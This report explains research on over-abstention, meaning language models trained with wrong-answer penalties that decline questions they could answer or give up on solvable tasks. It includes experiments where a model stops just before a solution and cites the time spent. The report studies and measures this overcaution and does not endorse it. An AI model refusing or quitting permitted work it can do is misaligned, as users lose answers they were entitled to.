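# Over-abstention and premature giving up in language models trained with wrong-answer penalties

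## What over-abstention is and why it arises

Over-abstention is a failure in which a language model declines questions it could have answered. It can appear when developers train a model with a reward that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". Developers add this penalty to stop models from making things up, but a model can also avoid every penalty by never answering.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model replies "I don't know". A tester then removes the option to decline and asks the same question a hundred times, and the model answers "Canberra" ninety-five times. The model declined the user's question even though it could produce the answer.

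An abstention is any response that doesn't commit to an answer, such as "I don't know", a refusal, or a claim that the task is impossible. Whether an abstention is a mistake depends on the payoffs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a penalty of λ points. A model with a 70% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3λ if it answers. This is +0.4 at λ = 1, where answering is better, and −2 at λ = 9, where abstaining is better. Over-abstention means abstaining when answering has the higher expected score under the stated payoffs, which happens when the model's chance of being right is above the break-even confidence of λ/(1+λ).

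Premature giving up is the same mistake in a multi-step task. The model stops, or declares the task impossible, when continuing had the higher expected payoff. For example, a coding model might abandon a bug after two failed fixes when a third had a good chance of working. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) formalizes this choice by adding a special action to the model's vocabulary. Picking that action halts generation immediately, triggers a fallback (such as a refusal or a handover to someone else), and gives the model a fixed reward between 0 and 1. In this setup, a model gives up too early if it picks the action when the expected payoff of continuing exceeds the fixed reward. The model faces this choice at every step, and the right decision depends on work it has not done yet.

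### How verifiable-reward training works

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then adjust its behavior in post-training. A common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a question, the attempt is graded by a program or against a reference answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The method suits mathematics, code and short factual questions, where answers can be checked without a human judging each one.

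A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples several responses to one question and compares them with each other. Say it draws eight responses to a trivia question, of which three are correct, four are wrong and one is "I don't know". Under a binary reward, a correct response gets 1 and everything else gets 0, so the group's mean is 0.375. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.625 for each correct response and −0.375 for each of the other five. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.48 here, which gives roughly +1.29 and −0.77. These final numbers are the advantages. In the notation of Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, the advantage of response *i* is

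Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Some related algorithms, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean and skip the division.

A response's advantage thus depends on the other responses in its group as well as on its own score. A reward of 0 is below average in a group with some successes, but it would be above average in a group full of negative scores. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal.

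In the example, the lone "I don't know" received the same downward push as the four wrong answers, because a binary reward scores an honest admission and a fabricated date the same. A guess is sometimes correct, and then it gets reinforced. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) states that under this reward, guessing never does worse than abstaining.

### The case for penalizing wrong answers

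In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base a general, two-part argument about hallucination on this incentive. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence.

The first half concerns pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that generating only valid statements is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as classifying statements as valid or invalid. When the data contain no pattern to learn, both classification and generation fail. Their standard example is birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the data contain no errors and include examples of "I don't know".

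In the second half, Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't remove these errors because of how models are graded. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday. Any date it names has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess has an expected score of about 0.003, while an abstention scores 0. They prove more generally that if a binary grader gives no points for abstaining, and at least one possible answer has some chance of earning a point, then abstaining is never the best response. They compare this to a student who fills in every blank on an exam because blanks earn nothing. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses, the one that guesses scores higher on any binary benchmark.

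"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but "I don't know" may score lower on it than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

The mathematics is hard to dispute, and Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial, but the causal claim is less secure. A survey of benchmarks establishes how tests score abstention, but it does not measure how much those scores influence developers' choices, and Kalai and colleagues did not train any models to find out.

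Their remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, because a mistake loses t/(1−t) points and "I don't know" loses none. A threshold of 50% implies a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) They want the penalty stated because no single model can be best under every unstated penalty, but a model that is told the penalty can adjust to it.

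The peer-reviewed successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It uses "open rubric" for a question that states how answers will be scored, and adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, including one that compares two OpenAI models. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined the other 63.2%. o4-mini therefore ranks first on accuracy alone. When the prompt asked for a best guess on every question, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

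The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini's abstentions, taken together, were not over-abstention. When instructed to guess, the model answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of errors. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so under a penalty of 1, declining those questions as a group was clearly the better policy, although the totals could still hide individual questions the model should have answered.

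In a second experiment, Gemini 3 Pro generated two answers to each question and abstained if they disagreed. Without a stated rubric, this safeguard cut the model's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1, the same safeguard raised the model's mean score from 0.46 to 0.55.

### The opposite risk

At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models in the *Nature* study had negative average scores without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. If scores like these drove training updates, they could push a model toward declining everything.

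A model that is right 40% of the time and answers every question earns an average of 0.4 under a binary reward. If the reward is instead +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, it earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Always abstaining earns 0 under both rewards, so it is worse than always answering under the first but better under the second.

But neither blanket policy need be the best one available. An average of 40% could come from questions of two kinds, half of which the model gets right 70% of the time and half only 10% of the time. The mean scores are then:

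| What the model does | Binary reward | Reward of +1 / 0 / −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Answers only the 70% half | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Declines every question | 0 | 0 |

The penalty gives the selective policy the highest reward, as its designers intended, but it also gives total silence a higher reward than the policy from which most models start. When training raises the reward from −0.20 to 0, a developer who watches only the reward curve will see progress, even though over-abstention leaves the model 0.20 below the selective policy.

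Mohamadi and colleagues observed both outcomes. They had found that stating a penalty in the prompt barely changed how often released models abstained, so they moved the penalty into training, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. At λ = 1, the share of wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. At λ = 20, it declined every puzzle.

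The model trained at λ = 20 abstained too much, even though a penalty of 20 justifies answering only above 95% confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model they had trained at λ = 10 with a penalty of 20, and it averaged 0.559 per question, whereas abstaining on every question scores 0. The same starting model, trained on the same puzzles, could therefore learn a policy that answered many of them and scored above 0 under the harsher penalty, but training at λ = 20 did not produce one.

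Che and colleagues used this kind of failure to reply to Kalai and colleagues. They accept that a rational agent facing the penalty would answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the break-even point. But a model in training changes in small steps, and a step that makes it decline one question can make it decline others. They claim that a rule that is right for a rational agent can therefore train a model to stop answering, if answering everything loses points on average and the questions share the machinery that decides whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues had proposed a way to score tests, so the reply does not undermine their case for open rubrics. It matters for developers who use the scoring rule as a training reward.

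### Telling the causes apart

A model may decline a question for at least three reasons: it lacks the ability to answer, a safety rule requires it to refuse, or its training rewarded declining more than trying. This report covers only the third. The responses alone often don't show which cause is at work, because "I don't know" looks the same in each case.

A forced-answer test separates lack of ability from the effect of the reward. The tester removes the option to abstain and checks whether the model gets the answer right. Che and colleagues built their main experiment around such a test. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small open model, on a mixture of questions it usually answered correctly and questions it usually got wrong, with a penalty for errors. They then tracked its behavior on 500 held-out questions of the easier kind. Before training, the median probability that the model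 would attempt one of these questions was 1.000. Within ten training steps, it fell to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time. It was over-abstaining by the strict definition, because in every run its chance of being right was above break-even, with 95% confidence, on at least 432 of the 500 questions.

In a control run, Che and colleagues repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000. This suggests that losses on hard questions had taught the model to decline easy ones in the original run. The experiment is narrow, however, because the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. Nobody has yet run the same test on refusals in free-form text.

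Safety refusals need a different check, because a forced answer can reveal ability there just as it does with over-abstention. A model that refuses to give instructions for building a weapon may well be able to supply them. The developer wants that refusal in order to prevent harm, so a higher chance of answering correctly does not make answering the better choice. If a safety rule blocks harmless requests, the right fix is to change which requests the rule covers rather than to change λ. Questions about capitals or arithmetic avoid most of this confusion, so they are useful for testing over-abstention.

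The wording of the prompt can also make a model abstain before any training with a penalty. Che and colleagues found that, before this training, the larger Qwen2.5-7B answered 91% of the questions within its ability when the prompt gave no option to abstain, but only 51% when it did. A developer who measures abstention only after training would attribute all of it to the reward, even though much of it was there from the start.

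## Setting the payoffs for answers and abstentions

A developer who wants a model to abstain selectively has to assign rewards to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. These three rewards determine the break-even confidence.

### The break-even confidence

Let p be the model's chance of being right on a question, and call the payoffs r_correct, r_abs and r_wrong. Abstaining earns r_abs for certain. Answering earns, on average,

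p · r_correct + (1 − p) · r_wrong

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even confidence:

p* = (r_abs − r_wrong) / (r_correct − r_wrong)

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's probability of being correct is above p*. With payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, p* equals λ/(1+λ), as in the previous section.

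C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) applied the rule to pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The best such system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalties for errors and rejections.

| λ | Break-even confidence | Correct answers needed to offset one error | Expected score of answering at 80% confidence |
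|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | +0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | −1.00 |

Only the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs matter. Adding the same amount to all three, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, leaves the break-even confidence where it was. Some researchers raise the penalty for errors and others raise the reward for abstaining, and the conversion between the two is

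λ = (r_abs − r_wrong) / (r_correct − r_abs)

Rewards of +1 for a correct answer, +0.3 for an abstention and −1 for an error are equivalent to λ = 1.3/0.7, or about 1.86.

The break-even confidence also rises more slowly as the penalty grows. Increasing λ from 1 to 10 raises it from 50% to 91%, but doubling λ to 20 adds only about four points. A model therefore needs very precise confidence estimates to behave differently under penalties of 10 and 20.

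Chow's rule is optimal for a system that knows p. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward after each attempt but is never given p, so experiments are needed to determine whether training on those rewards leads it to the right threshold.

### From costs to a penalty

In principle λ follows from what each outcome is worth in use. Let a correct answer be worth V, an error cost C and an unanswered question cost A. The payoffs are then V, −A and −C, and the conversion above gives

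λ = (C − A) / (V + A)

Suppose a company's support assistant saves $4 with each correct answer and costs $20 with each wrong one. If an abstention costs nothing, λ is 5 and the assistant should answer when its confidence is above 83%. If each abstention takes $2 of staff time, λ falls to 3 and the break-even confidence falls to 75%. If an abstention costs $8, λ is 1 and the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If an abstention costs $20, as much as a wrong answer, the assistant should always answer.

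Mohamadi and colleagues want λ to also reflect the time it takes to check an answer, which ranges from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof. They suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require 99% confidence. These values are illustrations and are not based on cost data. They advise choosing λ empirically, by looking at error rates, abstention rates and selective accuracy (the share of answered questions that the model gets right) on development data.

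A common objection to any such penalty is that users will leave a model that often declines to answer. If an abstention risks losing a customer, A in the formula is large and λ should be small. The objection is therefore compatible with the rule, and it may well be right for a casual chatbot whose errors do little harm.

But it exposes two weaknesses in the calculation. The company bears most of the cost of a lost customer, while the user bears much of the harm from a false answer, so a company that counts only its own losses will choose a lower λ than its users would. The harm from an abstention may also depend on how many came before it. A user may tolerate one "I don't know" but leave after the tenth. A fixed λ can't account for this, so a developer in this position would need a minimum coverage (the share of questions the model answers) as well as a penalty. The experiments below measured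 answers and abstentions, but not whether users stay.

### Does abstention follow the break-even value?

If training finds the threshold, a higher reward for abstaining should make a model abstain more often, and a weak model should start abstaining at a lower reward than a strong one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, with an added "I don't know" option. It kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and used GRPO to train two small models at each of four values of r_abs. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B was right on about 48% of the questions it chose to answer, and Qwen-3-4B on about 70%.

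| r_abs | Equivalent λ | Break-even confidence | Granite-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.60 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

Both models' abstention patterns fit the formula. Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% as the break-even confidence passes 48%, which is Granite's average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy stays above the break-even value throughout, and its abstention rate rises gradually.

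The totals also allow a rough check for over-abstention. If the questions Granite answered at r_abs = 0 were a subset of those it answered at −0.25, which the published figures can't confirm, then it had been right on about 44% of the questions it stopped answering. That is below the 50% break-even value, so declining them as a group was the better choice. At r_abs = 0.3, Granite declined every question, including the 21% that the r_abs = 0 version had answered with 71% accuracy. The break-even value at this setting is 65%, so declining those questions was over-abstention by the strict definition. The loss in average payoff was small, since the r_abs = 0 version would have averaged 0.32 per question under those payoffs, against 0.30 for declining everything.

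These results are weak evidence because Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions. A percentage near 50 then has a standard error of about 5 points, and the 71% above comes from roughly 21 questions. Granite's jump is far too large to be noise, but Qwen's smaller steps might be. At r_abs = 0, for instance, the trained Qwen had a lower average score (0.29) than the untrained model with the same option to abstain (0.38), but the test is too small to establish whether training made it worse. Jha and colleagues also prompted the models to answer only if certain, which is a far stricter standard than break-even values of 25 to 65% and makes the results harder to interpret.

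Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. This holds reasonably well for Qwen but not for Granite, whose share of correct answers fell to 15% and then to zero within that range.

A sensible payoff also has no effect on a model that never abstains. On a set of competition mathematics problems, untrained Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time even when allowed to, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses would have contained an abstention to reinforce. After training at r_abs = −0.25, it never abstained. This is one reason Jha and colleagues also tried first teaching abstention by example.

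Mohamadi and colleagues ran a larger test on the same medical questions. They used Reinforced Hesitation, the method from their puzzle experiments, to train Qwen3-1.7B at five penalties, then sampled 16 responses to each of 4,183 held-out questions. The last column below, again a rough calculation from totals, gives the share of correct answers on the questions that each model dropped compared with the model one row up.

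| λ | Break-even confidence | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy on the questions it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50.1% | n/a |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 39% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 49% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 69% |

In each row, accuracy on the dropped questions had been lower than the new penalty required, so dropping them as a group was correct. The model trained at λ = 2 was right on about 69% of the questions it still answered, which is just enough at that penalty. Judging by the totals alone, training moved coverage to about the right level.

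At λ = 10 the model declined 99.6% of the questions. Mohamadi and colleagues consider this consistent with the formula, because the break-even value is 90.9% and no medical model reached that accuracy even on the questions it chose to answer. Declining almost every question can therefore be close to the best available policy. Their argument isn't conclusive, because the λ = 5 model's 87% accuracy is an average over the 7% of questions it answered, and some of those may have been likely enough to be answered correctly to justify answering at λ = 10.

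The payoffs alone don't determine how often a model abstains. With λ = 1, the same dataset and about the same starting accuracy, Granite declined 78% of questions and Qwen3-1.7B declined 46%. The two studies used different models, prompts and training lengths, and any of these could explain the gap.

### What a high penalty gives up

The logic puzzles from the previous section are a cleaner setting, because a program can generate unlimited puzzles and check every answer. Mohamadi and colleagues trained on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven islanders, two thirds of them easy and the rest hard, at penalties (λ) of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Selective accuracy rose from 84% with no penalty to 95% at λ = 1, 97% at λ = 2 and more than 99% at λ = 10.

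Around step 80 of the run at λ = 10, the model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it was declining only 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model had kept its ability to solve puzzles and was still learning which ones to decline. A developer who stopped training at step 80 would have seen an abstention collapse. The λ = 20 model ended up declining every puzzle and did not recover within its 312 training steps. With only one run at that penalty, it is unclear whether more steps would have helped.

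(The exact rates need some caution. The main text puts wrong answers below 2% at every penalty from 1 upward, while the caption of an appendix figure gives 10 to 15% at the highest penalties.)

A model can have good averages and still over-abstain on particular questions. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles that the λ = 0 model usually solved and the λ = 10 model usually declined. The break-even value at λ = 10 is 90.9%. The λ = 0 model had solved three of the puzzles on 98 to 100% of attempts, but the λ = 10 model declined them 69 to 78% of the time, which was over-abstention if it had kept the same ability. The λ = 0 model had solved the other two on 86 and 88% of attempts, below the break-even value, so the λ = 10 model was narrowly right to decline them every time. The λ = 1 model made a clearer mistake. Its break-even value is only 50%, but it declined 53% of the time on a puzzle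 that the unpenalized model had solved on 84% of attempts.

The written reasoning suggests that a model sometimes fails such puzzles by giving up early. In one case the λ = 10 model followed the same steps as the λ = 0 model but stopped just before the solution, citing the time it had spent. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions. The stated reason was time or effort in 59% of them, and only 14% resulted from reasoning that had got stuck.

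They also tested the method on harder, more realistic material by training Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table gives the results on 2,538 validation problems. The four columns on the right show each model's score under different penalties for wrong answers, with a correct answer counting as 1 and an abstention as 0.

| Trained at | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score per 100 if an error costs 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
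|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 77.0 | 54.2 | 31.3 | −25.9 |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 81.4 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 25.1 |
| λ = 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 79.7 | 67.6 | 55.5 | 25.3 |
| λ = 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 76.6 | 66.1 | 55.7 | 29.5 |
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 60.1 | 54.6 | 49.1 | 35.4 |

Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduces wrong answers by about 8.7 percentage points and correct answers by 25.6, so the model gives up roughly three correct answers for each error it avoids. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the change lowers the score by 17 points per 100 questions. If an error loses ten points, the change raises the score by 61. The two models score equally when an error loses about 2.95 points. If an error loses less than that, the λ = 10 model abstains too much even compared with a model that answers everything.

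However, the developer could also choose the λ = 5 model. Moving from λ = 5 to λ = 10 removes only 2.5 points of errors and loses 19 points of correct answers, which is worthwhile only if one error outweighs about 7.6 correct answers. If one error cancels out five correct answers, the λ = 10 model scores 49.1, which is better than the 31.3 of the model that answers everything but worse than the λ = 5 model's 55.7. A team that compared its cautious model only with the unpenalized original would miss this over-abstention.

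Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes nearly half of the errors and loses less than one point of correct answers, a far better tradeoff than any later increase. The λ = 1 model also has the highest score in the table at error penalties of 3 and 5, ahead of the model trained at λ = 5. The gaps among the three middle models are small, and in a separate evaluation without random sampling, the λ = 2 model led at an error penalty of 5. Training with the penalty that applies in use is a reasonable default, but it does not reliably produce the best model for that penalty.

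As with the medical questions, declining a whole group of problems can score better than answering them all, even if many are solvable. The λ = 10 model abstained at least half the time on 878 problems, and the λ = 0 model was right on 75% of its attempts at them. That is well below 91%, so answering them all would lose points at λ = 10. The group may still include hundreds of problems that the model could solve nearly every time.

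Mohamadi and colleagues propose passing declined questions on to a less cautious model to recover some of the correct answers lost to abstention. Users would also see fewer abstentions, which would answer part of the objection about them. On MATH, a chain of models with λ = 10, 5, 2 and 1, in that order, gets 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong and leaves 4.6% unanswered, using about 1.5 queries per problem on average. The chain adds only a little here, because the λ = 1 model alone gets 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong with a single query.

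### One model for several penalties

Training a separate model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, and Kalai and colleagues had hoped for a single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the question states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by drawing the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each MATH problem, stating it in the prompt and scoring the response accordingly.

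The model abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better.

The mathematics explains why 3.6 is the natural comparison. The training objective is the average, over problems and penalties, of

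(1 if correct) − λ · (1 if wrong)

If the model ignores the stated penalty λ, replacing λ with its average of 3.6 doesn't change the objective, so training with varied penalties amounts to training at 3.6 with extra noise in the reward. To do better, the model has to learn to respond differently to different stated penalties, and in this run it did so only weakly. The result comes from one model and one training recipe, so a better method might still succeed. For now, a developer whose users differ widely in how much errors harm them has better evidence for training several models than for stating the penalty in the prompt.

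### The +1/0/−1 reward on factual questions

The main reported success for a wrong-answer penalty used λ = 1. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and another language model graded the responses. Their measure of truthfulness is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the average reward at λ = 1 expressed in points. These are the results for Llama when it could read retrieved documents:

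| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| +1/0/−1 reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |

The binary reward, which in this study gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else (equivalent to the usual 1 and 0), produced the most correct answers and almost no abstentions. The model trained with the penalty gave 20.1 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 3.7 points fewer correct ones than the binary-reward model. The additional questions it declined were therefore ones that the binary-reward model got right only about 16% of the time. This is well below the break-even value of 50%, so the abstentions were justified as a group.

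Other results suggest that the model had learned to recognize hard questions rather than simply to abstain more often on all questions. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the remaining 15.5%, while the model trained with a binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems not used in training, it abstained on only 2.7%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

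Wei and colleagues sorted the groups of responses sampled in training into two kinds to see how this selectivity arose. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining was the best response available, and its share grew as training went on. In groups with at least one correct answer, abstention became rarer. Because GRPO compares responses within each group, it can make abstention more common on some questions and less common on others.

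The method worked less well on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several linked facts. Both models scored slightly below zero on it after training, with or without retrieved documents, so declining every question would have scored higher. Without documents, Qwen's correct answers also fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, even though the model was abstaining too rarely overall.

CRAG scores improved at every model size that Wei and colleagues tried, though less for models that started out stronger. Truthfulness rose from 29.1 to 40.0 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 32.1 to 40.6 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *TruthRL* is therefore useful evidence that a penalty need not lead to collapse, but its starting conditions were favorable. With retrieved documents, untrained Llama already averaged +0.05 per CRAG question under these payoffs, so declining every question would not have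 improved its score.

Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward on CRAG. At −0.5, 0 and +0.5 (break-even values of 25%, 50% and 75%), the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, and truthfulness was 30.8, 37.2 and 34.7. They conclude that zero gives the best balance and that a positive reward encourages excessive abstention. However, their truthfulness measure also counts an abstention as zero, which favors the model trained with that reward. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained at +0.5 scores higher than the one trained at 0 (51.6 against 49.2). The experiment therefore supports a reward of zero only for deployments in which λ is 1.

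Comparing these figures with the results of Jha and colleagues again shows that the payoffs alone predict little about how often a model will abstain. Granite, which was right on 48% of the questions it answered, stopped answering altogether at an abstention reward of 0.3, while Llama, which was right on 53%, still answered two thirds of the questions at 0.5. The larger model, the retrieved documents and the training setup could each have contributed to this difference, but no experiment has separated their effects.

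Wei and colleagues tried a more elaborate reward, but it lowered truthfulness on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They sampled 256 responses from the untrained model to each training question and labeled the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. They then gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on those questions, in addition to the usual payoffs. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

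### Graders and format rules change the payoffs

The payoffs a model receives in training can differ from the ones the developer specified. When Wei and colleagues switched from a language-model grader to a rule-based one, training at +1/0/−1 collapsed. Truthfulness fell to −3.6 with 3.6% of answers wrong, so the model got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96% of the questions.

They attribute the difference to the language model's better handling of partly correct answers and subtle errors. The break-even formula suggests how this could work. Suppose a grader accepts only a fraction g of the answers that are in fact correct, perhaps because it rejects unexpected wording. The model's chance of receiving the reward is then p · g, and the break-even confidence rises to

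p* = λ / ((1 + λ) · g)

At λ = 1, a grader that rejects a quarter of correct answers raises the break-even probability of being correct from 50% to 67%. A grader that rejects half raises it to 100%, so answering never scores better on average than abstaining. Under a binary reward, the same flaw would slow learning but would not make abstaining more attractive than answering.

Mohamadi and colleagues found a mild version of this problem in their MATH runs. Between 10 and 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation, such as two ways of typesetting the same fraction. These made up about 1% of all responses, too few to change the overall pattern.

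Their format rules had a larger effect on the stakes. In the puzzle runs, a response that broke the required format or exceeded 4,096 tokens lost 1.5λ, which is one and a half times the wrong-answer penalty. Before training, the model exceeded the token limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. At λ = 20, each of these responses lost 30 points. Even if the model solved every easy puzzle it finished, attempting one would have had an expected score of 0.75 − 7.5 = −6.75, compared with 0 for a short "I don't know". Declining was therefore the better choice initially, even on puzzles the model could solve, and would remain so until the model learned to reason more briefly.

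## Teaching abstention by example

Reinforcement learning can't reward abstentions that a model never produces, so developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning. This trains the model to reproduce example responses, some of which say "I don't know".

Jha and colleagues skipped this step in their reinforcement-only run on MATH, and Granite ended up never abstaining. Training raised its share of correct answers from 46% to 66%, but the other 34% were wrong. Some of those problems were probably hard enough to put its confidence below the break-even point of 37.5%, where abstaining scores better than guessing.

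If a model abstains on a question with probability a, a group of G responses contains at least one abstention with probability

1 − (1 − a)^G

At Granite's starting abstention rate, one pass through the roughly 8,000 training problems would yield only about 20 groups of eight with at least one abstention. At an abstention rate of 5%, 34% of groups would contain one, and at 30%, 94% would, so a modest rate is enough to start from.

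Training can also make a model stop abstaining. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B no longer sampled any abstentions after a first stage with a purely binary reward, and a second stage that rewarded abstentions did not bring them back.

### The R-Tuning procedure

The best-known way to build the examples comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. As later researchers usually apply it, it has three steps:

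1. Ask the model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the reference answers.
2. Keep the reference answer where the model was right, and replace it with "I don't know" where the model was wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result.

Replacing reference answers was originally a variant in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Their main method kept every reference answer and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. They preferred this because replacing an answer removes a fact the model could have learned.

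The results with the replacement variant show how much depends on the labels. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, LLaMA-7B answered 44% of the questions and was right on 86% of those. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it answered fewer than 10%. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 27% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give. Many of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so the labels contained little information about its knowledge.

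Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, made the probe more reliable by sampling ten answers to each question. In their main experiments, a question counted as known only if all ten were correct. The cutoff plays the same role as the break-even confidence, so relabeling every question below 50% accuracy suits λ = 1, and relabeling those below 90% suits λ = 9. A cutoff of 100% doesn't correspond to any finite penalty. With that cutoff, the model learns to decline a question it gets right nine times out of ten, even though answering would earn 0.8 points on average at λ = 1.

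Cheng and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B and tested it on TriviaQA. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 45.1% of the test questions correctly in ten out of ten attempts, and the researchers counted these as known. After fine-tuning, it declined over two fifths of the known questions, or 19.2% of the whole test set. Because it had previously answered them correctly every time, declining them was over-abstention at any ordinary penalty, unless fine-tuning had also damaged its knowledge.

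### How the labels teach a habit of declining

Suppose that a model can't distinguish between the questions in some group, and that a fraction q of them carry the label "I don't know". If the model declines with probability a, the part of the fine-tuning loss that depends on this choice is

−q · log(a) − (1 − q) · log(1 − a)

The loss does not contain λ and is lowest at a = q. A model that always gives its most likely response will then decline the whole group if q is above one half. It may also do so at a lower q, because "I don't know" is a single response, while the remaining probability is split among many different answers.

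Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, found evidence that such groups are common. In the model's internal representations, they found many pairs of nearly identical questions where one kept its answer and the other was relabeled "I don't know". They call this a static conflict. Their training sets also contained four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer, so q would be about 0.8 for questions the model can't tell apart.

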